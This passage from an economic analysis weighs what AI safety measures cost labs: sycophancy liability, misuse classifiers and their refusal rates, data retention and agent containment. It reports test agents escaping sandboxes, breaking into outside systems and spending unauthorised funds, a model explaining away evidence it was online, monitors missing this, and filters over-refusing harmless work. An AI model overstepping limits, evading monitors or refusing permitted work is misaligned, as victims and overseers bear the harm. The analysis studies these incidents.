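| OpenAI | Tests for sycophancy, and a rule that bad behaviour can block a release even when users like the model | Slower releases and the loss of some popular updates |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, a less validating default model | Complaints from users and, according to Turley, a weaker connection with them |
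| OpenAI | Reminders to take breaks, searches for talk of self-harm, alerts to parents and plans for a restricted model for teenagers | Less time in the app and less privacy for users |
| Character.AI | No open-ended chats for under-18s, and age checks | Its main feature for an entire age group |

Character.AI gave up the most. In October 2025 it limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day, then lowered the limit until a full ban on their chats took effect on 25 November (Fortune, 2025). The company said it was going further than its competitors (Fortune, 2026). Teenagers who wanted to keep chatting could switch to another company's chatbot, so Character.AI lost their business without necessarily making them safer.

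It is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed to these changes. Character.AI, which faced several suits, cited pressure from regulators, including a federal inquiry into seven companies. OpenAI released GPT-5 nearly three weeks before the Raines sued, so their case cannot have caused the change of model, though Garcia's suit had already shown that such claims were possible. After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations, and it later added alerts for parents. Bad publicity and employees' own concerns may have mattered as much as the prospect of paying damages.

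Courts can also order safeguards directly. In April 2026 a California judge required OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order does not bind OpenAI's rivals, but nine states suing over similar conduct could set a standard that other labs expect to face too.

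### How much of the harm a lab pays for

In the break-even test, liability raises the share of harm that the lab bears, though that share usually stays well below 100%. If OpenAI expects to pay for a user's death, preventing that death saves the company money, even when the user enjoyed the conversations that led to it.

Causation is hard to prove because many people who harm themselves were ill before they used a chatbot. In a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, but the figure doesn't distinguish people ChatGPT made worse from those who were already unwell. In its answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI blamed Adam's misuse of the product and said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. The families have one advantage over people who sued tobacco companies, because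 chat logs record the product's exact responses to each user.

Disclaimers can also reduce what a company pays. OpenAI's website warned that ChatGPT could make mistakes, and in *Raine* the company pointed to terms of use that forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm and tell users they rely on it at their own risk. These terms are less useful against someone like Suzanne Adams, who never agreed to them. A lab may therefore find it easier to defend itself against its own customers than against strangers, even though strangers can't influence it as buyers.

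Most people with small losses never sue. If flattery leads a million people to waste $100 each on bad business ideas, the damage is $100 million, but no one will hire a lawyer over $100. Even serious harm produces few claims. If 1,000 people each suffer $1 million of harm, 50 sue, and half of those recover the full amount, the company pays $25 million of the $1 billion, or 2.5%. A court can add punitive damages to make up for victims who never sue, but the US Supreme Court has said that these should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Even if the court added nine times the compensation in every successful case, the company would pay only 25% of the harm. Suits by states can make the company pay for more of the harm, because an attorney general can act for many people at once.

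The last limit is what the company can pay. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in late 2025, so this limit has little effect on claims over individual deaths. It matters more for a start-up like Character.AI, which plaintiffs sued along with Google, and for a catastrophe that would bankrupt even a large lab.

### Whether insurers reward care

Insurance can weaken the safety incentive that liability creates. Suppose a lab faces $50 million a year in expected claims and pays an insurer a fixed $60 million to cover them. A safeguard that halves the claims saves the insurer $25 million and the lab nothing. If the premium falls by $25 million once an inspector confirms that the safeguard works, the lab has the same financial incentive to adopt it as it would without insurance, whatever its rivals do.

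Insurers have so far been wary of covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. A lab with such an exclusion has to pay the excluded claims itself, which gives it more reason to be careful as long as it can afford them. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower.

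Some insurance depends on safety practice. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, audits AI agents against its own standard and offers cover for those that pass. This gives companies that sell agents a reason to meet the standard, but the insurance covers fairly ordinary business failures. Insurers have little data to price the risk that a chatbot contributes to a suicide, and even less to price the risk of a catastrophe.

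### The sums beside revenue

The settlements with known values come from related areas of law. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over copyright, and a judge gave the deal preliminary approval in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Continue to Dominate California IP Litigation in 2026* (2025). That was slightly more than Anthropic's revenue for the quarter, but a year later the company was earning as much in about eight days. If a lab keeps growing, a settlement that is large relative to its revenue can soon become a small one.

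Meta's settlement with the states in August 2026 is closer to the claims against OpenAI. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) lists changes that directly reduce engagement, including a default limit of two hours a day for under-18s and a block on use between midnight and 6 am, both of which only a parent can lift. The $17 billion is about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue, but it would be about ten months of OpenAI's revenue at its end-of-2025 rate of about $20 billion a year.

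The private suits involve smaller sums. If OpenAI settled all 33 coordinated cases for $10 million each, it would pay $330 million, or about six days of revenue at that rate. Whether avoiding such settlements justifies reducing flattery depends on how many users would leave. Suppose a less flattering model costs OpenAI 1% of its revenue, or $200 million a year, half of which would have been profit. The change pays for itself if it prevents ten such settlements a year. If it costs 5% of revenue, in line with the increase in daily users that Turley's memo called for, it has to prevent 50 a year.

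New suits have joined the coordinated group at a rate of about 25 a year. At $10 million each, preventing them all would justify losing about 2.5% of revenue, but no change to a model's tone would prevent them all. Private suits of this size can therefore justify safeguards that users barely notice, such as a test for sycophancy, but not a model that many users dislike. Avoiding a settlement with the states on Meta's scale would justify a larger loss, since $17 billion is what OpenAI would lose over 34 years from a 5% fall in revenue.

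## Filters that stop misuse

A *misuse filter* checks requests and answers and blocks those that could help someone do serious harm, such as planning a cyberattack or developing a biological weapon. Most of the potential victims of such misuse have no dealings with the lab, whereas a flattering chatbot mainly harms the person talking to it. The filter protects these outsiders, but it can subject honest customers to delays, wrongful refusals and monitoring of their work.

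Dangerous requests are so rare that even an accurate filter mostly stops honest people. Suppose one request in 100,000 would help an attacker, and a filter catches every such request but also refuses 0.05% of harmless ones. It would refuse about 50 harmless requests for every dangerous one. Customers notice when the filter refuses their harmless requests, but the people it protects from an attack never learn of it and aren't paying the lab.

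### How a filter decides

Anthropic trains its filters from a written set of rules, called a constitution, that separates permitted topics from restricted ones. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the main model may explain the properties of household chemicals but may not help anyone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model writes many example conversations of both kinds, and other models, called *classifiers*, learn from them to tell the two kinds apart. One classifier checks the user's request. Another checks the answer as the main model produces it, repeatedly estimating how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

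Lowering a classifier's blocking threshold catches more dangerous requests but refuses more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. A lab needs a better classifier to reduce both kinds of mistake.

### What the filters cost to run

Anthropic's prototype filter refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, its chat service, because the designers had put resistance to attack first. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version that covered only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased the computing needed to answer by 23.7%. The model blocked 95% of a set of automated attacks with the filter, compared with 14% without it.

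The increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so some customers are affected more than the average customer. Refusals also depend on how much the rules cover. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it wrongly flagged about 1.74% of traffic.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduce the computation needed for filtering by putting a very small check in front of a larger one. The small check is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes while writing its answer. For one open model, they calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, which reads the request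 and the answer together, and the system then combines the two scores. Fewer than 1% of the exchanges the probe flags end in a refusal.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs and paid people to attack them:

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Customer queries refused | Serious failures per million attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
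| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The last three designs had only two, five and one serious failures, so their ranking on robustness is uncertain. The fall in computing cost is much clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design adds about 1% to computing cost when it protects Claude Opus 4. A lab that spends $100 million on answering queries would pay an extra $23.7 million for the 2025 filter, but about $1 million for the final design.

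Wrongful refusals fell by less than the 87% Anthropic advertises. That figure compares 0.38%, the increase in refusals across 5,000 conversations, with 0.05%, the share of individual queries flagged during a month of traffic. In the table, which uses the same measure for every design, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Engineering therefore removed most of the extra computing the filters need, but a smaller share of the wrongful refusals.

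### A deliberately blunt filter

Filtering restricted customers much more when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the filtered version of Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch and passed them to a less capable model. The alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while engineers refined the filter. In terms of the break-even test, Anthropic accepted a less useful product to avoid the cost of a delay, which makes commercial sense because it earns most of its revenue from its newest models. It had also moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards.

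Security professionals complained within a day. In *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026), IBM researcher Valentina Palmiotti said the model rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". An immunologist complained that the word "cancer" had set off the biology filter, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. The interruptions affected under 5% of sessions but fell heavily on people whose whole job is biology or security.

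Anthropic had also limited the model's help with developing advanced AI, without telling the users affected. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, though Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, would have preferred it to drop them entirely. Customers can take a task elsewhere if they see it refused, but if limits are hidden, they have to wonder whether any poor answer was deliberate. That doubt could damage trust in a lab more than visible refusals would.

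The next version gives the best measure of how much the filters reduce performance for paying customers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, while Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Both use the same underlying model, so the filters probably account for most of the gap of about five points. Fable 5.1 still beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 37.3%. A lab with a lead that large can use a filter that would make a weaker product uncompetitive.

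There is little evidence that customers left. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests among different labs' models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). His business benefits when customers spread their work among labs, and he gave no numbers. But Anthropic did change the product in response to complaints. In August it announced an update that cut biology interventions by about 85% in its own tests. When it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

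OpenAI gave its customers the opposite message on the same day, warning that the safeguards on its forthcoming model, Astra, might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The interruptions could affect long-running tasks and work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* contrasts the two companies' tones, but their products had become more alike. A customer who left Claude to avoid interruptions could also face them at OpenAI, so Anthropic probably lost less business than it would have if its main rival had no similar safeguards.

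### Who keeps the monitoring data

Filters that judge one conversation at a time can miss misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic began keeping every Fable 5 prompt and answer for at least 30 days to look for such misuse. Many business customers had contracts for *zero data retention*, under which the lab discards their data once the model has answered, but Anthropic withdrew that option for Fable 5.

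Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* called the change a huge adjustment for businesses. The online commentary *Zero, with an asterisk* reports that Microsoft, which resells the model, told its employees the next day not to use it for work. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discusses the problem in its prospectus. A wrongful refusal affects only one answer, but a retention rule can lose the lab a customer such as a bank, whose legal duties may forbid it from handing over the data.

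Anthropic's solution was Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers and announced alongside Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how it works. The monitoring data stays in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Anthropic's automated systems scan a moving window of recent activity for signs of serious misuse and send any alert to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no one at Anthropic has to read the data.

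This arrangement moves part of the safety tax to the customer. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that they must also staff the queue of alerts. They seem willing. One customer Anthropic quoted said the safeguards let it use AI in parts of its business where it previously could not. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, but the benefit is plausible because regulated firms could not easily buy the model on the earlier terms. Anthropic's advantage over rivals is smaller because, according to The Stack, OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

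Customers' interests do not always match outsiders', though. A bank has a strong reason to act on an alert that a thief is using its account, but less reason to report that one of its employees has used the model to attack another company, since the report could expose the bank to a lawsuit.

### What a lab gets back

Customers' and outsiders' interests coincide most closely when accounts are stolen. Some of the misuse Anthropic found involved business customers' stolen login credentials. A thief can run up the customer's bill and make an attack appear to come from the customer's account, so the customer benefits directly when monitoring catches the theft. Business buyers already pay for this kind of protection in other software. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, so its return has to come from keeping customers it would otherwise lose.

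The same monitoring may protect the lab's own models from *distillation*, which means using a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. Anthropic says people often do this on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts, so detecting coordinated accounts helps a lab slow imitators as well as attackers. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5's filters block distillation along with biology and cybersecurity. Part of the spending would therefore make commercial sense even for a lab with no interest in preventing attacks.

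Keeping permission to sell a model is potentially worth much more. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for nearly three weeks after learning of a weakness in its filters. The government cited national security, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic trained an additional classifier before the restrictions ended. Suppose a model earns $10 million of profit a day and a ban would last 19 days, costing the lab $190 million. A stricter filter that lowers the chance of a ban that year by ten percentage points is then worth $19 million, or about 0.5% of the year's profit. The filter pays for itself as long as wrongful refusals cost the lab less than that.

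This return exists only because a government is prepared to act, and it may reward too much caution. Anthropic found in tests that less capable models, including some from competitors, could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified in the report that alarmed the government. The additional classifier made Fable 5 interrupt more of its customers' harmless coding. If Anthropic's account is right, the classifier reassured officials but did little to prevent attacks. A lab that expects such scrutiny has a reason to refuse more requests than public safety requires.

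A filter might also spare a lab the blame for an attack, but a lab can expect to bear only a small share of the harm. A hospital shut down by criminals who used an AI model would have to identify the model and prove that it made a difference, which is hard when attackers use many tools. Monitoring can increase the lab's share, as OpenAI found when families in Tumbler Ridge accused it of ignoring a warning from its own systems. Sending alerts only to customers might protect Anthropic from that accusation, but a court could ask why the company had arranged not to see them.

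The return on a filter also depends on what the lab would have done without one. Anthropic considered the model underlying Fable 5 too dangerous to sell without restrictions, so the filters made it possible to sell Fable 5 to the public. A lab willing to release such a model without a filter gains no sales by adding one. The least cautious lab therefore has the weakest financial reason to build a filter, unless regulators or courts intervene.

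### More precise or merely weaker?

A lab can reduce wrongful refusals by 85% either by retraining its filter to be more precise or by raising the threshold for refusing a request. Honest customers would be equally pleased with either, but raising the threshold may let more dangerous requests through. Suppose a million requests include 100 dangerous ones, and the old filter catches 99 of them while refusing 5,000 harmless requests. A retrained filter might still catch 99 while refusing only 750 harmless requests. If the lab instead raises the old filter's threshold until harmless refusals fall to 750, the filter may catch only 60 dangerous requests.

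Most of the available evidence suggests that Anthropic's filters became more precise. In biology, the company rewrote the rules to describe allowed harmless uses in more detail, retrained the classifier and continued to block professional research in fields such as virology and toxicology. In cybersecurity, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new models reports that Fable 5.1's filters flagged every example in a test set of harmful exchanges and resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5's. Outside testers did not get a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) from Fable 5.1 alone. Its filters also blocked significantly less defensive programming than Fable 5's.

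Part of the 60% reduction came from Anthropic relaxing a rule. Fable 5.1 may search a program's source code for security flaws, which Fable 5 could not. The change probably gives attackers little, because Claude Opus 5 was already allowed to do this. In a test of finding and exploiting flaws in open-source software, Opus 5 made some progress in 79.4% of trials and Mythos 5.1 in 78.7%. Mythos 5.1 was much better at turning flaws into attacks, achieving the most serious result on 17 targets compared with 4 for Opus 5, but Fable 5.1 still blocks that work.

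The percentages also look better because the first filter blocked nearly all biology, which made it easy to improve. A lab could make any later version look good by launching with a very blunt filter. In August, Anthropic described the 85% figure as a fall in all biology-related interventions, but in September it described the figure as a fall in interventions on harmless elementary and medical questions. These measures would differ if the update also let through more of the dangerous requests.

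Data retention is the clearest case of commercial pressure weakening a safeguard. Anthropic had argued that scanning each interaction and immediately discarding the data was not enough to detect sophisticated misuse, but it still let eligible businesses use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the new system was ready. One of its reasons for keeping the data was that thieves can steal credentials from established companies, even though those companies are unlikely attackers themselves. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June rule still applied to subscribers outside the enterprise plans, who had less bargaining power.

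Outside evaluators could measure precision by running the old and new filters on the same confidential set of requests, classified under one fixed set of rules. They would need to publish both error rates for each field and list separately any requests that became acceptable because the rules changed. To measure the commercial cost, a lab could randomly vary the safety margin among a small group of users and compare cancellation rates. It would also need to know how many alerts were real misuse, but under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards the customers investigate the alerts, so Anthropic will learn this only if they report back.

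## Keeping AI agents inside their limits

To measure a model's full ability to attack computers, labs switch off its misuse filters during tests and rely on *containment*, the technical limits that keep an AI agent away from systems it has no permission to touch. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. The labs could not blame customer misuse, and most of the victims had no part in the tests. The incidents therefore help show how much of the harm from an accident falls on the lab that caused it.

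### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, several OpenAI models working on a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were trying to pass the test. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data.

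OpenAI searched its records and kept finding more cases of agents exceeding their instructions. By mid-October it had published 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one case, an agent paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude entered outside organisations' systems during tests built by a partner firm. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it online. In the case with the most serious impact, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic found a fourth case in August. Meta (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026) and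 Google (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026) confirmed similar break-ins.

### What the accidents have cost

The largest loss so far is probably research time. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It mentions "significant cost and delays" without giving a figure, and it took some of the new precautions in response to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and later paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) points out that both companies kept developing new models.

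Delaying a model can quickly become expensive. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and adjusted operating margin imply a profit of roughly $28 million a day. If a late model reduced that profit by a tenth for a month, the company would earn about $83 million less.

OpenAI also drew criticism for how it disclosed the attack. Tom's Hardware notes that Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not say its models had carried it out until 21 July, ten days after the attack. Slow detection explains much of that delay, since OpenAI says it did not connect its models to the break-in until 20 July. However, in late May one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives publicly pressed the company for a fuller explanation.

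In July, Anthropic described its incidents as mainly operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe the systems were simulated. It corrected this account in September, concluding that Claude had tended to explain away evidence that it was on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing its task. Audits before the models' release had given no sign of misalignment this severe, which is awkward for a company whose customers rely on its safety measurements.

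Even so, disclosure was partly voluntary. Anthropic reached two of the first three organisations it had harmed, and neither had noticed anything. If it had kept quiet, it would probably have borne almost none of the harm. A lab that cared only about profit would therefore search its records less thoroughly or run fewer dangerous tests, even though it needs those tests to decide which safeguards a model requires. A legal duty to report harm would remove some of the advantage of not looking for it.

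On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not write to the responsible agency until 10 September, when it used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

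Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". An inquiry was to examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that the company's chief strategy officer apologised to members of parliament.

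In November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaching security rules or failing to report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also reports that a government review suggested a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. Under such a law, containment would have value even when it failed, because a lab could use its precautions as a defence.

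The possible penalties in Europe are easier to quantify. The European Commission's AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Formal investigations could open in December and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). For Anthropic, 3% of sales in the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion. But lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). A 10% chance of a $1 billion fine would have an expected cost of $100 million.

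There is little sign that either company lost contracts over the incidents. Neither mentions any lost contracts in its published accounts. Anthropic grew more slowly in the third quarter, but the slowdown had too many possible causes to be evidence of lost contracts. Customers also had less reason to leave than after an ordinary data breach, because the agents had not taken their data.

### How much is worth spending on containment

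Economists have a standard way of calculating how much a company should spend to prevent losses like these. It comes from Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), whose curve also appears in Tsoy's analysis of wrong answers. Let *v* be the probability of an accident without any extra spending, *L* the loss it would cause and *z* the amount spent on prevention. *S* is the probability that remains after that spending. The company chooses *z* to minimise

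> z + S × L

In this model, more spending always lowers the probability, but each additional dollar lowers it by less. The company should therefore stop when the next dollar would reduce its expected loss by one dollar.

Gordon and Loeb studied two families of curves:

> S = v / (αz + 1)^β
>
> S = v^(αz + 1)

Here α and β describe how effective the spending is. For either family, the best amount to spend is at most 1/*e* (about 37%) of the initial expected loss, *v* × *L*.

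The second family shows where the 37% comes from. On these curves, every extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. If *k* is that proportional rate and *x* equals *k* × *v* × *L*, the best spending as a share of the expected loss is

> ln(x) / x

This share is zero when *x* is 1, peaks at about 37% when *x* is *e* (about 2.72), and falls again as *x* grows. When *x* is below 1, even the first dollar spent saves less than a dollar, so the company should spend nothing.

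The result is a ceiling for these two families, not a recommended budget. Jan Willemson's *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006) constructed other curves that fit the basic assumptions but justify spending about half of the expected loss. Containment may not fit the assumptions. If an agent can find whichever gap the engineers leave open, closing the first nine of ten gaps might achieve very little and closing the last a lot.

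Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly probability of an accident is

> 0.2 / (1 + z)

with *z* in millions of dollars. Without any spending, the probability is 20%. If an accident would cost the lab $100 million, its total expected cost in millions is *z* + 20/(1 + *z*). This is lowest when (1 + *z*)² is 20, which makes *z* about $3.5 million. If outsiders would lose another $300 million, society's expected cost is *z* + 80/(1 + *z*), and the best *z* rises to $7.9 million.

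| Losses counted | Best spending | Remaining chance of an accident | Spending as a share of initial expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's $100 million | $3.5 million | 4.5% | 17% |
| The lab's $100 million and outsiders' $300 million | $7.9 million | 2.2% | 10% |

The lab bears a quarter of the harm but spends 44% of the socially best amount, because the first few million dollars prevent the most accidents. Stopping at $3.5 million still leaves society about $4.5 million a year worse off. The gap is much larger for catastrophes. If outsiders stood to lose $10 billion, the socially best amount would rise to about $44 million, while the lab's own best amount would stay at $3.5 million. Insurance might not cover such a loss either. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity for a catastrophic AI incident.

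The calculation also depends on the lab judging the danger correctly. If it thought the chance of an accident was 1% instead of 20%, its expected loss would be only $1 million, and by the same formula it would spend nothing. Labs may have underestimated the danger in a similar way in 2026. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It later found that the current version of these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cybersecurity filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

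Both labs had already paid to develop these safeguards. The filters had to stay off for the tests to work, but running the monitors would have cost relatively little. If the labs had known how likely an accident was, their own interests would probably have been reason enough to run them. They had misjudged the risk, and bearing a larger share of the harm would not by itself have corrected that.

Further improvements may be harder. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the most worrying case. Claude repeatedly insisted that it was in a simulation, so the monitor classified the case as causing no real harm.

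### How investors react to security breaches

A breach may also reduce a listed company's share price. Economists measure this effect with an *event study*, which compares the share's return in the days around an announcement with the return expected from movements in the wider market.

Ordinary data breaches mostly have small effects on share prices. *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) studied attacks on listed American companies between 2005 and 2017. Shares in companies that lost customers' financial information fell by roughly 1% over the three days around the announcement. The loss in market value was much larger than the attacks' direct costs, and sales growth also suffered. Attacks that took no such information had no clear effect. *Much Ado about Nothing* (Richardson, Smith and Watson, 2019)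 found an average fall of less than 0.3%, with little lasting effect on company performance except after a few enormous breaches.

Some losses last longer. Lending, Minnick and Schorno (2018), in *Corporate Governance, Social Responsibility, and Data Breaches*, estimated that breached companies' shares underperformed by 3.5% over a year, though other causes are harder to rule out over a period that long.

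Romanosky's *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016) used a database of more than 12,000 incidents to study recorded costs instead of share prices. A typical incident cost the company less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of its yearly revenue. The average data breach cost nearly $6 million because a few cost far more than the rest. Most companies therefore have little financial reason to fear an ordinary breach, though the rare huge one may justify a large security budget.

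These companies were mostly victims of attacks on their own systems. In 2026 the labs' software attacked other people's systems, which may worry customers less and governments more. No event study can measure how investors reacted to Anthropic's first disclosures, because its shares did not begin trading until 19 November, months after it reported the break-ins, and the opening price already reflected investors' views of them.

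Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17% above the $83 offer price, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). They fell below $83 within a week but stood about 45% above the offer price on 4 December, according to two Fortune articles. At the first day's valuation, a 1% loss would have been about $17.5 billion, which would justify spending about $58 million on containment on the curve in the example. But nobody could detect a 1% effect among such large price swings without knowing exactly when the news arrived. The next unexpected incident, or a formal European investigation, would provide a better test.

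A rival's accident can also hurt a lab. Kamiya and colleagues found that cyberattacks exposing customers' financial information also lowered the share prices of other companies in the same industry. Anthropic had no part in the Medicare breach, but it appeared alongside OpenAI before the Australian parliamentary committee that heard OpenAI's apology.

The breach by OpenAI's agent could also affect Anthropic's expansion. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reports that planning authorities may now give more weight to a company's benefit to the community when they consider new data centres. OpenAI and a partner are seeking approval for a 612-megawatt site in Sydney, while Anthropic has a local partner for a 2.16-gigawatt site in Queensland. If Anthropic lost its site because of the breach, it would be because AI companies share a reputation, as nuclear companies do.

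### Containment that protects the lab's own assets

A lab has a much stronger reason to pay for containment when it also protects the lab's own property. The most valuable property is often the *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for its training and without the lab's filters. The lab would lose business if a thief sold access to the model, but cyberattacks using the model would mainly harm outsiders.

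OpenAI's agents showed that the two risks are closely connected. Their activity knocked out an internal OpenAI service before the Hugging Face break-in, and they later reached secret credentials in one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI responded by tightening access to model weights and isolating its tests more strictly.

Anthropic began a similar effort in April, before it knew about its own incidents. It had concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. If each engineer cost $500,000 a year and the work took three months, their pay came to about $19 million. Postponing the features may have cost more. No law or agreement among labs required the work,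 so Anthropic's decision to do it is good evidence that protecting weights can make sense for a lab acting alone.

| Measure | Benefit to the lab | Benefit to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer accounts with access to model weights | Makes theft harder | Fewer stolen models without filters |
| Blocking outgoing connections from computing clusters by default | Makes it harder to copy weights out | Keeps agents off other people's systems |
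| Removing training tasks that reward cheating | A more dependable product | Agents less willing to break rules |
| Checking tests run by partner firms | Mostly protection from penalties and bad publicity | Stops agents reaching real targets |
| Searching old records for break-ins | Lessons for later tests, but also legal trouble | Victims can repair the damage |

In the example, suppose the same containment also protects the lab against a theft that would cost it another $100 million and is as likely as the accident. The best amount for the lab to spend rises from $3.5 million to $5.3 million. The best amount for society rises to $9 million, so the lab now spends 59% of the amount that is best for society, up from 44%.

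Removing flawed training tasks also helps a lab commercially, because customers dislike coding agents that cheat. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. To test the effects of such flaws, it later trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

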